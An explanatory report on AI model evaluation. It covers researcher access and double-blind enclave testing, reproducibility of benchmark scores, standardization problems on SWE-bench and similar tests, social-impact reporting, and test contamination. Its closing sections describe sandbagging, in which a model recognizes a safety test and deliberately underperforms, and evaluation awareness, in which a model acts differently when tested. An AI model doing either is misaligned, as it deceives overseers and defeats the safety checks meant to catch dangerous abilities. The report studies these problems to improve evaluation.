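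Evaluators have to be careful with that last option, because a small imitation may lack a dangerous ability that the original has, or have weaker safeguards. Compressing the original to save memory can also affect its performance. This objection is therefore a good reason to fund computing power for evaluators, but not to keep weights secret.

### Between closed models and published weights

#### Legal protection for researchers

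Researchers who test a closed model without an invitation may break its terms of use, especially if they try to make it misbehave. They may also fear being accused of hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court interpreted the act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. But *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency (NTIA), notes that this and other cases have not fully dispelled researchers' fears.

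A "safe harbor", created by a company's promise or by law, would help by protecting researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow certain rules. To be much use, it should also stop companies from closing those researchers' accounts, since researchers who lose access can't continue their work even if they are protected from lawsuits.

A safe harbor would let people test a model without asking first, which comes close to the main benefit of openness. The weights could stay private, but researchers would have only the access the API already gives, so they still could not look at activations or training records. Companies would also need a way to distinguish researchers from criminals who claim to be doing research. Requiring people to register and report their findings would help, though it would bring back some of the need for permission that a safe harbor is meant to remove.

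#### The AVERI pilot

Secure computing can let an evaluator test a closed model without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator. When an evaluator tests the model through its API, the developer receives the questions and may train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable property.

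In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an experiment that avoided both risks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to a student having seen the exam paper. One of the evaluators was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank. Its leader, Brundage, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it wants outside auditing to become "effective and universal". AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, on unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

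*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a test works. Trask, of OpenMined, also co-authored *Beyond Release* with Solaiman.

1. One side starts a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory. The operator of the computer cannot read the contents. The side that starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.
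2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check that this is the software they agreed to.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, along with the code that each needs. The code runs only if both sides approve it.
4. Either side can hide parts of its code that contain trade secrets. The hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
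5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the results go to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive them.

In the pilot, Google could not see AVERI's questions or the model's answers, and AVERI could not see the weights. AVERI graded the answers and sent Google a confidential report. Neither published a safety score, so the public can learn about the method from the pilot but not about how safe Gemini is.

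It also fell short of the design in two ways, which MINT Research describes. Some of Google's code was too difficult to convert to approved functions, so AVERI had to accept code it could not fully inspect. Google's own cloud service also signed and verified the fingerprint. This second weakness is serious because Trask and colleagues say the protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against the user, and here the cloud provider also owned the model under test.

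The encryption itself should add less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code reviews took more effort. The model fitted on a single processor, and the researchers have not yet shown that the method works for models that need many.

Even a perfect enclave would not make a model open in the sense that matters most to critics of hand-picked reviewers, since Google still had to agree to the test and supply the model. AVERI also received only the model's answers, which Casper and colleagues call black-box access. A future version could let evaluators run agreed tests on the model's activations, and a law could require companies to take part. In the audits that Illinois will require, enclaves could let auditors do some of the work without obtaining a company's secrets.

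Casper and colleagues also suggest simpler methods. A company could admit auditors to a secure room, much as nuclear plants admit International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, or build an API that runs the auditors' tests on the weights without letting them copy anything. Any of these arrangements can still produce a poor evaluation, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out.

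#### Public computing resources

In 2023, Solaiman also called for governments to pay for the computing power that independent reviewers lack, and for grants for shared computer clusters. She accepted that AI developers might fund outside research too, but said their grants should protect critical work.

GovAI, an AI policy research organization, has suggested linking such support to closed models. In comments to NTIA, it proposed a secure research API connected to the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and data. More trusted researchers would get deeper access. If a public body decided whom to trust, developers could no longer choose only reviewers they liked, although that body might have its own biases.

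Public computing resources would most help research on open-weight models, which anyone can download but few can afford to study in depth. For closed models, funding achieves little unless the developer agrees to give researchers access or the law requires it.

### What Solaiman probably meant

The summary of Solaiman's remarks at Disrupt supports only the weaker reading of "open access", that more people outside AI companies should be able to test the companies' models. It doesn't show that she asked every developer to publish its weights. She was also speaking about evaluators inside companies whose best models are closed, so it would be natural for her to discuss access to those models.

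Solaiman also argues in her papers that people may be unable to use the weights they are given, so she is probably calling for more than access to weights.

Solaiman would probably not be satisfied if companies only invited a few more evaluators of their choosing. The 2025 paper says that outsiders' access should depend on the research they want to do, and warns about the people a selective process overlooks. A company could address both points without publishing its weights, but it would have to give up some control over who tests its models and what they look at.

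## What makes an evaluation reproducible

Outsiders with access to a model can test it, but to check someone else's score they also need to know how the original tester got it. Even then, a careful rerun may not give exactly the same score because a language model's output is usually partly random, so a reproducible result has to include a margin of error.

Published scores often come without the details needed to reproduce them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a database of about 230,000 results, in which model providers named the platform that ran their model only 2% of the time. They disclosed important settings, such as how much randomness they allowed, less than 25% of the time.

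### From a model to a score

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that choices at every stage of benchmarking can affect the result, which makes any two scores hard to compare.

The tester first chooses a version of the model, and the public name may not show which one. In April 2025, Meta had a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by having people vote between pairs of answers. Meta had customized that version to appeal to human preferences, and it was not the one people could download from Hugging Face. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the votes for review, added the downloadable version and updated its policies.

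Identical weights can produce different answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that results can vary with the company hosting a model and the version of the software running it. Providers also often compress models to save money, which can make them less accurate.

The next choice is the prompt, which contains the task, usually with instructions and sometimes with a few solved examples. Even the order of the examples can affect the score. Most testers leave these details to a harness, the software that gives the tasks to a model and grades its answers. Hugging Face researchers found that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, had scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They traced the gap to different harnesses. For example, one harness might check which answer letter the model ranks as most likely, while another compares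 the probabilities of the full answers. IBM Research says scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 points.

Tools can matter just as much. A model with a search engine may look up a fact it would otherwise get wrong, or even find the benchmark's answers. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes agent tasks that each contain a whole project, which the model works through with tens or hundreds of tool calls. If the tester stops every run after 50 calls, a model that needs 60 will fail a task it could have completed. More elaborate tools don't always help, though. The team behind the database found that the software wrapped around an agent greatly affected its cost without necessarily improving its performance.

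The number of attempts can change a score more than anything else in the setup. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task scores 30% with one attempt per task. With five attempts, it scores 83% if one success is enough, because all five fail only 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). If at least three of the five must succeed, it scores 16%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and extra attempts don't help on a task the model cannot solve at all.

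Developers can also get extra attempts by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. Arena has defended its pre-release testing, estimating the benefit at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the usual rating formula, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of votes rather than 50%. Arena adds that the benefit shrinks to zero as new votes come in. That defence would not work for a fixed benchmark, which has no new votes to correct a lucky score.

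Sampling settings control how the model picks each token. The main one, temperature, changes how strongly the model favours likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%, and at 0 the model always picks the first. A low temperature therefore improves accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is right and reduces it where that answer is wrong. Another setting limits the length of the answer. If the limit is too low, a model that reasons at length may run out of space before it reaches a conclusion.

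Then a person or a program has to grade the answers. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, notes that automated grading, often by another language model, makes it easier to evaluate different models consistently. But an automated grader can also make consistent errors. If it accepts one in ten wrong answers, a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly will score 73%. Changing or updating the grading model could remove those three points.

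Grading is harder still when a transcript runs to hundreds of pages and evaluators need a language model to help them read it. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn that this gives evaluators wide freedom in their analysis, which threatens reproducibility. Their software keeps the list of behaviours to look for in a reusable file and lets a reader trace every label back to the part of the transcript it describes. They tried it on an evaluation in which agents had produced almost 13 million tokens.

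Finally, the tester has to combine the results. Suppose the model solves 320 of 400 easy tasks and 30 of 100 hard ones. It has solved 70% of all the tasks, but the average of its scores on the two groups, 80% and 30%, is 55%. The result also depends on how the tester counts crashes. If 20 of the 500 runs crashed and the tester leaves them out, the same 350 successes become 73%.

### Rerunning a test and confirming its conclusion

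A successful rerun shows that the reported score was probably not a fluke or a mistake. But it uses the same tasks and setup as the original, so it repeats any faults in them. Someone has to try a different test to find out whether the conclusion is right.

If a company says its new model is better than the old one at finding software flaws, another team could test both models with new tasks and a different harness. The scores might be much lower because the new tasks are harder, but that would not contradict the company's claim if the new model still did better. If it did worse, the original tasks might have been unrepresentative, or the two tests might measure different skills.

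Agreement between two benchmarks can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused requests, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. Two benchmarks that mainly measure refusals would tend to agree even if neither tested truthfulness.

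Outsiders can't do either check properly if they don't know what the first tester did. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticizes AI companies for reporting results from internal evaluations that no one else can access. Solaiman made a related point after Disrupt in a guide she co-wrote for people who build tests for agents. The guide, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), says that keeping methods, code and data private makes the work harder for others to scrutinize or build on.

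Some secrecy is justified. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the website of ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, argues that evaluators should report enough for others to understand and trust their results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the post makes a case for maximum transparency but would still allow evaluators to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. For a test about biological weapons, the evaluator could publish the settings and the grading method and let a second trusted team rerun the secret tasks, which is better than asking the public to trust one team alone.

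### The work by UK AISI and EvalEval

On 22 September 2026, three weeks before Disrupt, the UK AI Security Institute and EvalEval presented their work on this problem in a Hugging Face blog post, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*. Its lead author was Avijit Ghosh, an AI policy researcher at Hugging Face. The institute publishes Inspect, software it describes as a way to run structured, repeatable tests and keep detailed logs of them. EvalEval has a common format for results, called Every Eval Ever, and a tool that converts Inspect's logs into it. Solaiman is a senior author on the paper about that format.

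The format puts each evaluation run into one JSON file, a kind of text file that software can read easily. It has four main parts, and testers can attach a second file with the results for individual tasks:

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a test run or from a paper or leaderboard |
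| Model | Its name, and the API or local software that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, number of samples and similar choices; for agents, their tools and sandbox |
| Results | The score, its scale, whether higher is better, and any margin of error |
| Individual tasks (optional) | Prompts, answers, correct answers and scores; for agents, every tool call |

The database records whether a higher score is better, because a score of 0.31 is poor on many coding tests but fairly good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better. It also keeps conflicting results side by side, including both LLaMA 65B scores, and the records show that these came from different harnesses. Contributors cannot quietly overwrite an accepted result.

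By 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, many of them variations on popular ones. The results came in 31 formats, and the project has automatic converters for three widely used harnesses: Inspect, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness. Coverage is uneven, with five companies accounting for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated models.

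Contributors may leave fields blank, and the record then shows what is missing. This lets the project collect old results that would fail a stricter standard, but a correctly formatted result may still be impossible to reproduce.

The Every Eval Ever team checked how well published scores hold up by rerunning models on tasks from HELM's leaderboard. They converted the official scores and their own to the same format, then compared them. IBM Research reports that the results "aligned nicely" overall, without giving a figure, and that the team traced the mismatches to defects in procedure. This is encouraging, but HELM is a favourable case, since it is among the shared protocols that Batzner and colleagues say have made AI testing more reproducible. A score in a company's launch announcement, with no harness or settings attached, could be much harder to match.

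Cost is another obstacle. The team estimated that reproducing the database's results would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which need far more computing. Sharing results saves others from paying to repeat the same test. But reusing a stored score doesn't verify it, so somebody still has to pay to rerun the tests behind the most important results.

### Whether 73% is better than 70%

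Even with a complete record, a small difference between two models' scores may be due to chance. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 73% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Those tasks are a sample of all the tasks the benchmark could have contained, and with a different sample either score might have been a few points higher or lower.

The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a score p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For A, this gives √(0.70 × 0.30/500), or about 2.05 points, and for B it gives about 1.99 points. If the two results are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 1.99²), or about 2.9 points.

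A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference of 3 points, from about −2.6 to +8.6. Because the interval includes zero, this result doesn't show that B is better, nor does it show that the models are equal, since B could be eight points better.

More tasks would narrow the interval. With about 1,740 tasks per model, the interval around a measured gap of 3 points would just exclude zero. But the measured gap varies from test to test, so if B really is 3 points better, about half of all tests of that size would measure a smaller gap and fail to exclude zero. A careful tester would want about 3,550 tasks per model, which would give a four-in-five chance of excluding zero.

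There is a cheaper way to get a clearer answer if both models attempted the same 500 tasks. The tester can compare them task by task. Their results might look like this:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 335 | 15 |
| A fails | 30 | 120 |

The totals are still 350 successes for A and 365 for B. The models got the same result on 455 tasks, so the difference comes entirely from the other 45, of which B won 30. The standard error of the difference is now √(45 − 15²/500)/500, or about 1.3 points, and the interval runs from about +0.4 to +5.6, which favours B.

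This works because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the sample contains many hard tasks, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. If the models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 204 tasks and the standard error would again be about 2.9 points. For a 3-point gap on 500 tasks, the confidence interval excludes zero only if the models disagree on fewer than about 60.

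Two leaderboard totals aren't enough to make this comparison, so testers have good reason to publish the optional file of individual results. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, also recommends using statistical methods to compare models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) includes methods for these comparisons in its advice on running a shared collection of tests.

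The same arithmetic can help judge a rerun. If another tester repeats A's test with the same tasks and setup, only the model's randomness should change the result. The two scores should then be within about 5.7 points of each other at least 19 times in 20, and usually much closer. A rerun score of 60% would be a strong sign that something in the setup had changed.

But a margin of error accounts only for random variation. The 14.9-point gap between LLaMA 65B's two scores is about five times the standard error in this example, and adding tasks would not have closed it. A narrow interval can also be misleading if the tester left out runs that crashed.

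### Services that change or combine models

All of this assumes that the second tester can find the same model, which may be impossible with a commercial service. The provider can update the model without changing its name. It can also use a router, which sends each request to one of several models, for example simple questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. The user may never learn which one answered.

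A router can change a service's score even if none of the models changes. Suppose a service randomly sends each request to one of two models, one that would score 80% on a benchmark and another that would score 60%. If half the requests go to the better model, the service scores 70%. If the provider raises that share to 65%, perhaps because it has spare processors that week, the score rises to 73%.

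Leaderboards have to decide whether they are ranking single models or whole services. In June 2026, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face complained about a leaderboard and was told that it tests services. That is a reasonable description of what a customer buys, since a business choosing a chatbot cares about the answers it will get, including the effects of any router, filter or hidden instructions.

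A service's score is a poor guide for anyone who wants to learn about a model. A researcher can't use it to decide whether one training method is better than another, and a regulator can't use it to decide whether a particular model crosses a danger threshold. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can't use it to compare that model with a closed one either, since the closed competitor may be several models working together. A leaderboard that ranks services and downloadable models in the same table should label each entry as one or the other.

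A test of a service can still be partly reproducible. The tester can record the dates, the account type, the settings and any model name the service returned with each answer, and can repeat the test over several weeks to see how much the score drifts. If the tester also keeps the full transcripts, other people can grade the old answers and check whether they agree with the original grader, even if nobody can get the same answers from the service again.

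It would help to know when the model behind an API changes, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that item response theory can detect such changes. This statistical method, also used in many school exams, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. In a simple version, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A model gets a question right half the time if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about 88% of the time if its ability is two units higher. If a service suddenly fails many questions well below its estimated ability, somebody may have replaced the model.

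Such checks could use very few questions. For several of the benchmarks they studied, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten, chosen according to the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. A tester could ask a few questions every day and repeat the full evaluation only when the answers looked unusual. A router would be harder to monitor than a single replacement because the answers might come from a different mixture of models each time.

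Even if testers detect that a model has changed, they can go back to the old version only if the provider keeps a fixed copy and lets them use it.

### When a reproducible test measures the wrong thing

A benchmark can give reproducible but misleading results, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy. For example, a company might use multiple-choice questions from medical exams to test whether its chatbot gives patients safe advice. Everyone who reruns the test may get 90%, but the chatbot could still be dangerous, because patients describe their symptoms vaguely, leave things out and do not provide a list of possible answers.

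Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* advises benchmark makers to define the ability they want to measure, measure only that, and choose tasks that represent it. It also advises them to study the model's errors and explain why a good score supports their claim. For the medical chatbot, that would mean testing it on realistic conversations and having doctors judge whether its advice was safe.

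A model may also recognize a safety test and deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could detect "naive" sandbagging from patterns in a model's answers, but their method might miss a more skilful kind. A model that hid a dangerous ability whenever it recognized the test could get the same reassuring score on every rerun.

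## What standardizing evaluations would involve

Solaiman's call for standardized evaluations could refer to any of four things:

- The tasks. Everyone gives models the same questions or jobs.
- The way testers run them. Everyone uses the same prompts, tools, number of attempts and grading.
- The report. Everyone publishes the same details in the same form.
- The score that triggers action. Everyone agrees beforehand which result obliges a developer to add safeguards or hold a model back.

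People can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. EvalEval's common format, for example, standardizes how results are reported, but contributors can still run any test however they like. Two companies can also use the same tasks and get scores that aren't comparable.

### The same tasks, run differently

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, shows that shared tasks guarantee little. Each task comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the problem description and the code from before the fix, and has to write the change. Hidden tests then check whether the change works and whether it has broken anything else. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

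In May 2026, Benjamin Arnav, who had written OpenAI's critique of the benchmark, compared how companies had run it. He reported in *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* that Anthropic had changed its method in nearly every release since Claude 3.7, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were counting different sets of tasks. The table shows four scores that Anthropic published side by side when it launched Claude Opus 4.6, and what Arnav and the companies have disclosed about each.

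| Model | Score | Tasks counted | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 500 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 500 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 477 | 4, when OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | Apparently all 500 | 10 |

The companies' own documents support much of his record. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* confirms that the company dropped a planning tool it had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet and began counting all 500 tasks. In its system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic described averaging five runs of Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning off and doing 25 runs of Opus 4.6 with it on. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives the 477-task subset and the average over four tries. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its own machines, so it counts 484.

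Arnav concluded that almost none of the scores in Anthropic's table were comparable, which is too strong because some of the differences in testing have little effect. Averaging more runs makes a score more precise without biasing it up or down. Turning reasoning on changed Opus 4.5's score only from 80.9% to 80.6%. The missing tasks could matter more. A score of 80.0% on 477 tasks could mean anything from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would have solved. But when Epoch AI checked how its own exclusions affected one model's published score, the difference was only 0.1 points.

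Even small effects matter when the top three models are less than a point apart. Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score to 81.4% just by telling the model to use its tools more, write its own tests first and reason thoroughly. Extra computing power made a much larger difference to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. It scored 72.5% normally and 79.4% when Anthropic let it make several attempts, threw out those that broke existing tests, and had another model pick the best of the rest. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model above 75%, whether Opus 4 needed them would depend on which method was used.

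A single setup would make comparisons easier, but it could put some models at a disadvantage. On Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% with a shared harness and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with the shared harness, so it led by about eight points or less than one, depending on which harness GPT-5.2-Codex used. Using the shared harness for both models holds the software constant, while using OpenAI's harness for its model is closer to what OpenAI's customers would get. Arnav suggests having an outside tester run both setups and publish both scores, which seems better than making everyone choose one.

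### Standard tests with faulty tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In one case, the tests rejected any solution that did not include a function called "get_annotation", although that name did not appear in the instructions.

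OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws its recommendation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, had adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard. CAIS explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it tests every model with the same setup. This removes one source of unfairness but does not fix the faulty tasks.

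The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete solution. For others, models may have guessed or remembered requirements that the instructions left out.

OpenAI may have had a motive for retiring the older benchmark, since, as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out, leaked tasks can make rival models look better than they are. Outsiders can still check OpenAI's examples because the tasks are public.

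None of this work settled what a developer should do about a high score. When OpenAI published *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), it treated the ability to complete software tasks as a key part of its "Medium" risk level for autonomous models. By April 2025, one version of o3 had scored 71%, but OpenAI decided the model fell short of "High" risk for AI self-improvement because it did poorly on more open-ended work. That was a reasonable judgement from several tests, but another company could decide differently based on the same score.

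### What developers report about harm to people

Evaluations of harm to people are much harder to standardize than evaluations of coding, where success is fairly clearly defined. Solaiman has recognized this difficulty in her own research. For *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) held workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government to work towards a standard approach.

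"Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society" lists seven subjects that testers can examine before anyone has decided how a system will be used: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. Five broader categories cover effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of authority. A tester can measure stereotypes directly in a model's answers, but has to study the system in use to find out whether they lead to discrimination.

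The framework offers a common list of subjects to evaluate, a step that comes before agreeing on tasks. For bias, its authors thought a permanent set of tasks would be a mistake because evaluation "cannot be fully standardized and static". The meaning of social categories changes between cultures and over time, and many tests rely on groups protected by American law or United Nations guidelines. A company could therefore pass a standard bias test and still treat people badly in a country whose social divisions the test omits.

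*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025), an EvalEval study with Solaiman as a senior author, used the seven subjects to find out what developers and outsiders report. The team examined 186 reports developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It also interviewed ten people who worked for developers.

The researchers scored the detail of each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They searched for third-party work by type of harm, so almost everything they found would contain an evaluation, but they included developers' release reports whether or not those mentioned harm. The scores measure how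 much detail a report contains, not how good the evaluation was.

Hugging Face did not set much of an example. Its own reports averaged 0.43, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 1.30 for Google.

Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had also declined. Meta reported detailed bias results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the labour behind data and moderation. Outsiders can't easily supply this information even with the model's weights, because only the developer knows whom it employed and on what terms.

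A standard report could at least make such omissions obvious. But developers would need a reason to fill it in. One interviewee said companies often run these evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". That supports Solaiman's insistence on government rules as well as her call for standards.

### Crash tests, accounts and encryption

AI evaluators could borrow from standards in other industries. Arnav points to crash tests and accounting, and claims that every other high-stakes industry has stopped letting companies measure themselves. This isn't quite true of accounting, since companies still prepare their own accounts, which auditors then check. The process for choosing encryption standards is a third model.

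| | Who sets the standard | Who tests | What the result tells people |
|---|---|---|---|
| European crash ratings | Euro NCAP, which has the backing of governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups | Approved laboratories | How well the car did in a set of crashes |
| American company accounts | The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body | Auditors whom the company pays, with an oversight board to inspect them | Whether the accounts follow the rules |
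| US encryption standards | NIST, after a public competition | Cryptographers anywhere attack the candidates; accredited laboratories check products | Which methods federal agencies may rely on |

#### Crash ratings

Euro NCAP began publishing its ratings in 1997. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but Volvo got it five months later. Carmakers now take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has updated its tests many times and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. Arnav thinks AI evaluators should do at least this.

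He hopes competition will have a similar effect on AI companies. Once one submits to independent tests, the others will look suspicious if they refuse. This might work for coding scores, which customers care about. It is less likely to work for tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, because most of the victims would not be customers, whereas car buyers expect to ride in the cars they buy.

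Strengthening a car door to pass a side-impact test also protects people better in similar crashes. When a model memorizes the answers to a benchmark, however, only its score improves.

#### Accounting rules

The United States developed common accounting rules after the Great Depression exposed how misleading companies' own figures could be. After more corporate scandals, it created a board in 2002 to oversee auditors. Common reporting rules had not been enough when auditors had reasons to go easy on their clients.

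Financial accounts have a common unit, money, and an auditor can trace an entry back to a bank statement or an invoice. AI evaluators have no common unit for adding up a model's bias, hacking ability and electricity use. They could still copy accounting's standard report format, with fixed headings and an explanation for anything missing, and let readers weigh the risks themselves.

#### Encryption standards

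In 1997, NIST invited cryptographers to propose a replacement for the ageing US encryption standard. It published 15 candidates, let anyone try to break them, and in 2000 chose one designed by two Belgians. It later ran a similar process to find methods that could resist quantum computers. This approach is closer to what Solaiman seems to want than the other two models, because anyone could find a flaw and prove it without being appointed.

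Encryption methods can be made public because a good one stays secure even when attackers know everything about it except the key. The questions in an AI test are similar to the key, since the test's method can be public but the questions lose much of their value once they are known. Questions take longer to replace, though, because experts may need days to write and check a single difficult task, while a computer can generate a new key in an instant.

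NIST could run a competition for testing methods. Researchers would propose ways to measure, say, a model's hacking ability, and others would try to get misleadingly good scores on them. The winning method would deserve more trust than one that companies drew up in private to test their own models.

### What CAISSI and other public bodies do now

No public body in the United States yet does for AI what Euro NCAP does for cars. The government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, was called CAISI until the administration adopted the term "Super Intelligence". Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as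 cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

It also evaluates foreign models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both have published weights, so it could test them without an agreement with the developer.

Much of its other work concerns methods. Its publication NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics of language model evaluations, and the centre is asking for comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves people's ability to do something. According to NIST, it also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to help evaluate AI before agencies adopt it. This agreement could have more influence than the guidance. If agencies bought only models that had gone through a particular test, many developers would put their models through it even without a law.

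CAISI's predecessor founded an international network of government bodies in 2024 to work on the science of evaluation. The network has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. They have published shared practices and a list of unsettled questions. CAISI also has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it may resist attempts to turn those practices into binding international rules.

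### Leaked, rehearsed and recognized tests

The main objection to standard tests is that they may stop working once everybody uses them. There are three ways this can happen.

#### Leaks

A public test can end up in a model's training data. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks without memorized answers, but has memorized the answers to a random fifth of all the tasks, it will score 68%. That eight-point increase is far larger than the gap between the leading models on SWE-bench Verified.

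OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details of the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some original fixes, but the test didn't measure how much the leaks had raised their overall scores.

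Filtering training data doesn't reliably keep test questions out. Anthropic removed documents from Opus 4.5's training data if they overlapped too much with its tests or contained a "canary", a distinctive string that test makers add so that developers can exclude the material. Rephrased questions and answers from AIME, a school mathematics competition, still got through. On one question, the model reached a wrong fraction whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but it gave their sum as 237, the correct answer.

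#### Rehearsal

Developers can also train a model to do well on a type of question without showing it the actual test. This is harder to judge, because practice on realistic coding tasks may make a model better at coding. It becomes a problem when the skill doesn't carry over to work that looks different. The rapid rise in scores on SWE-Bench Pro could reflect real progress, practice on similar questions, or both, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

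#### Recognition

A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better than it would with real users. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar when it detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

There is now good evidence that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on a simple program that used the internal activations of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. At each model's best layer, the program could pick out the test prompt from a pair containing one of each kind more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal is far from perfect, and it doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

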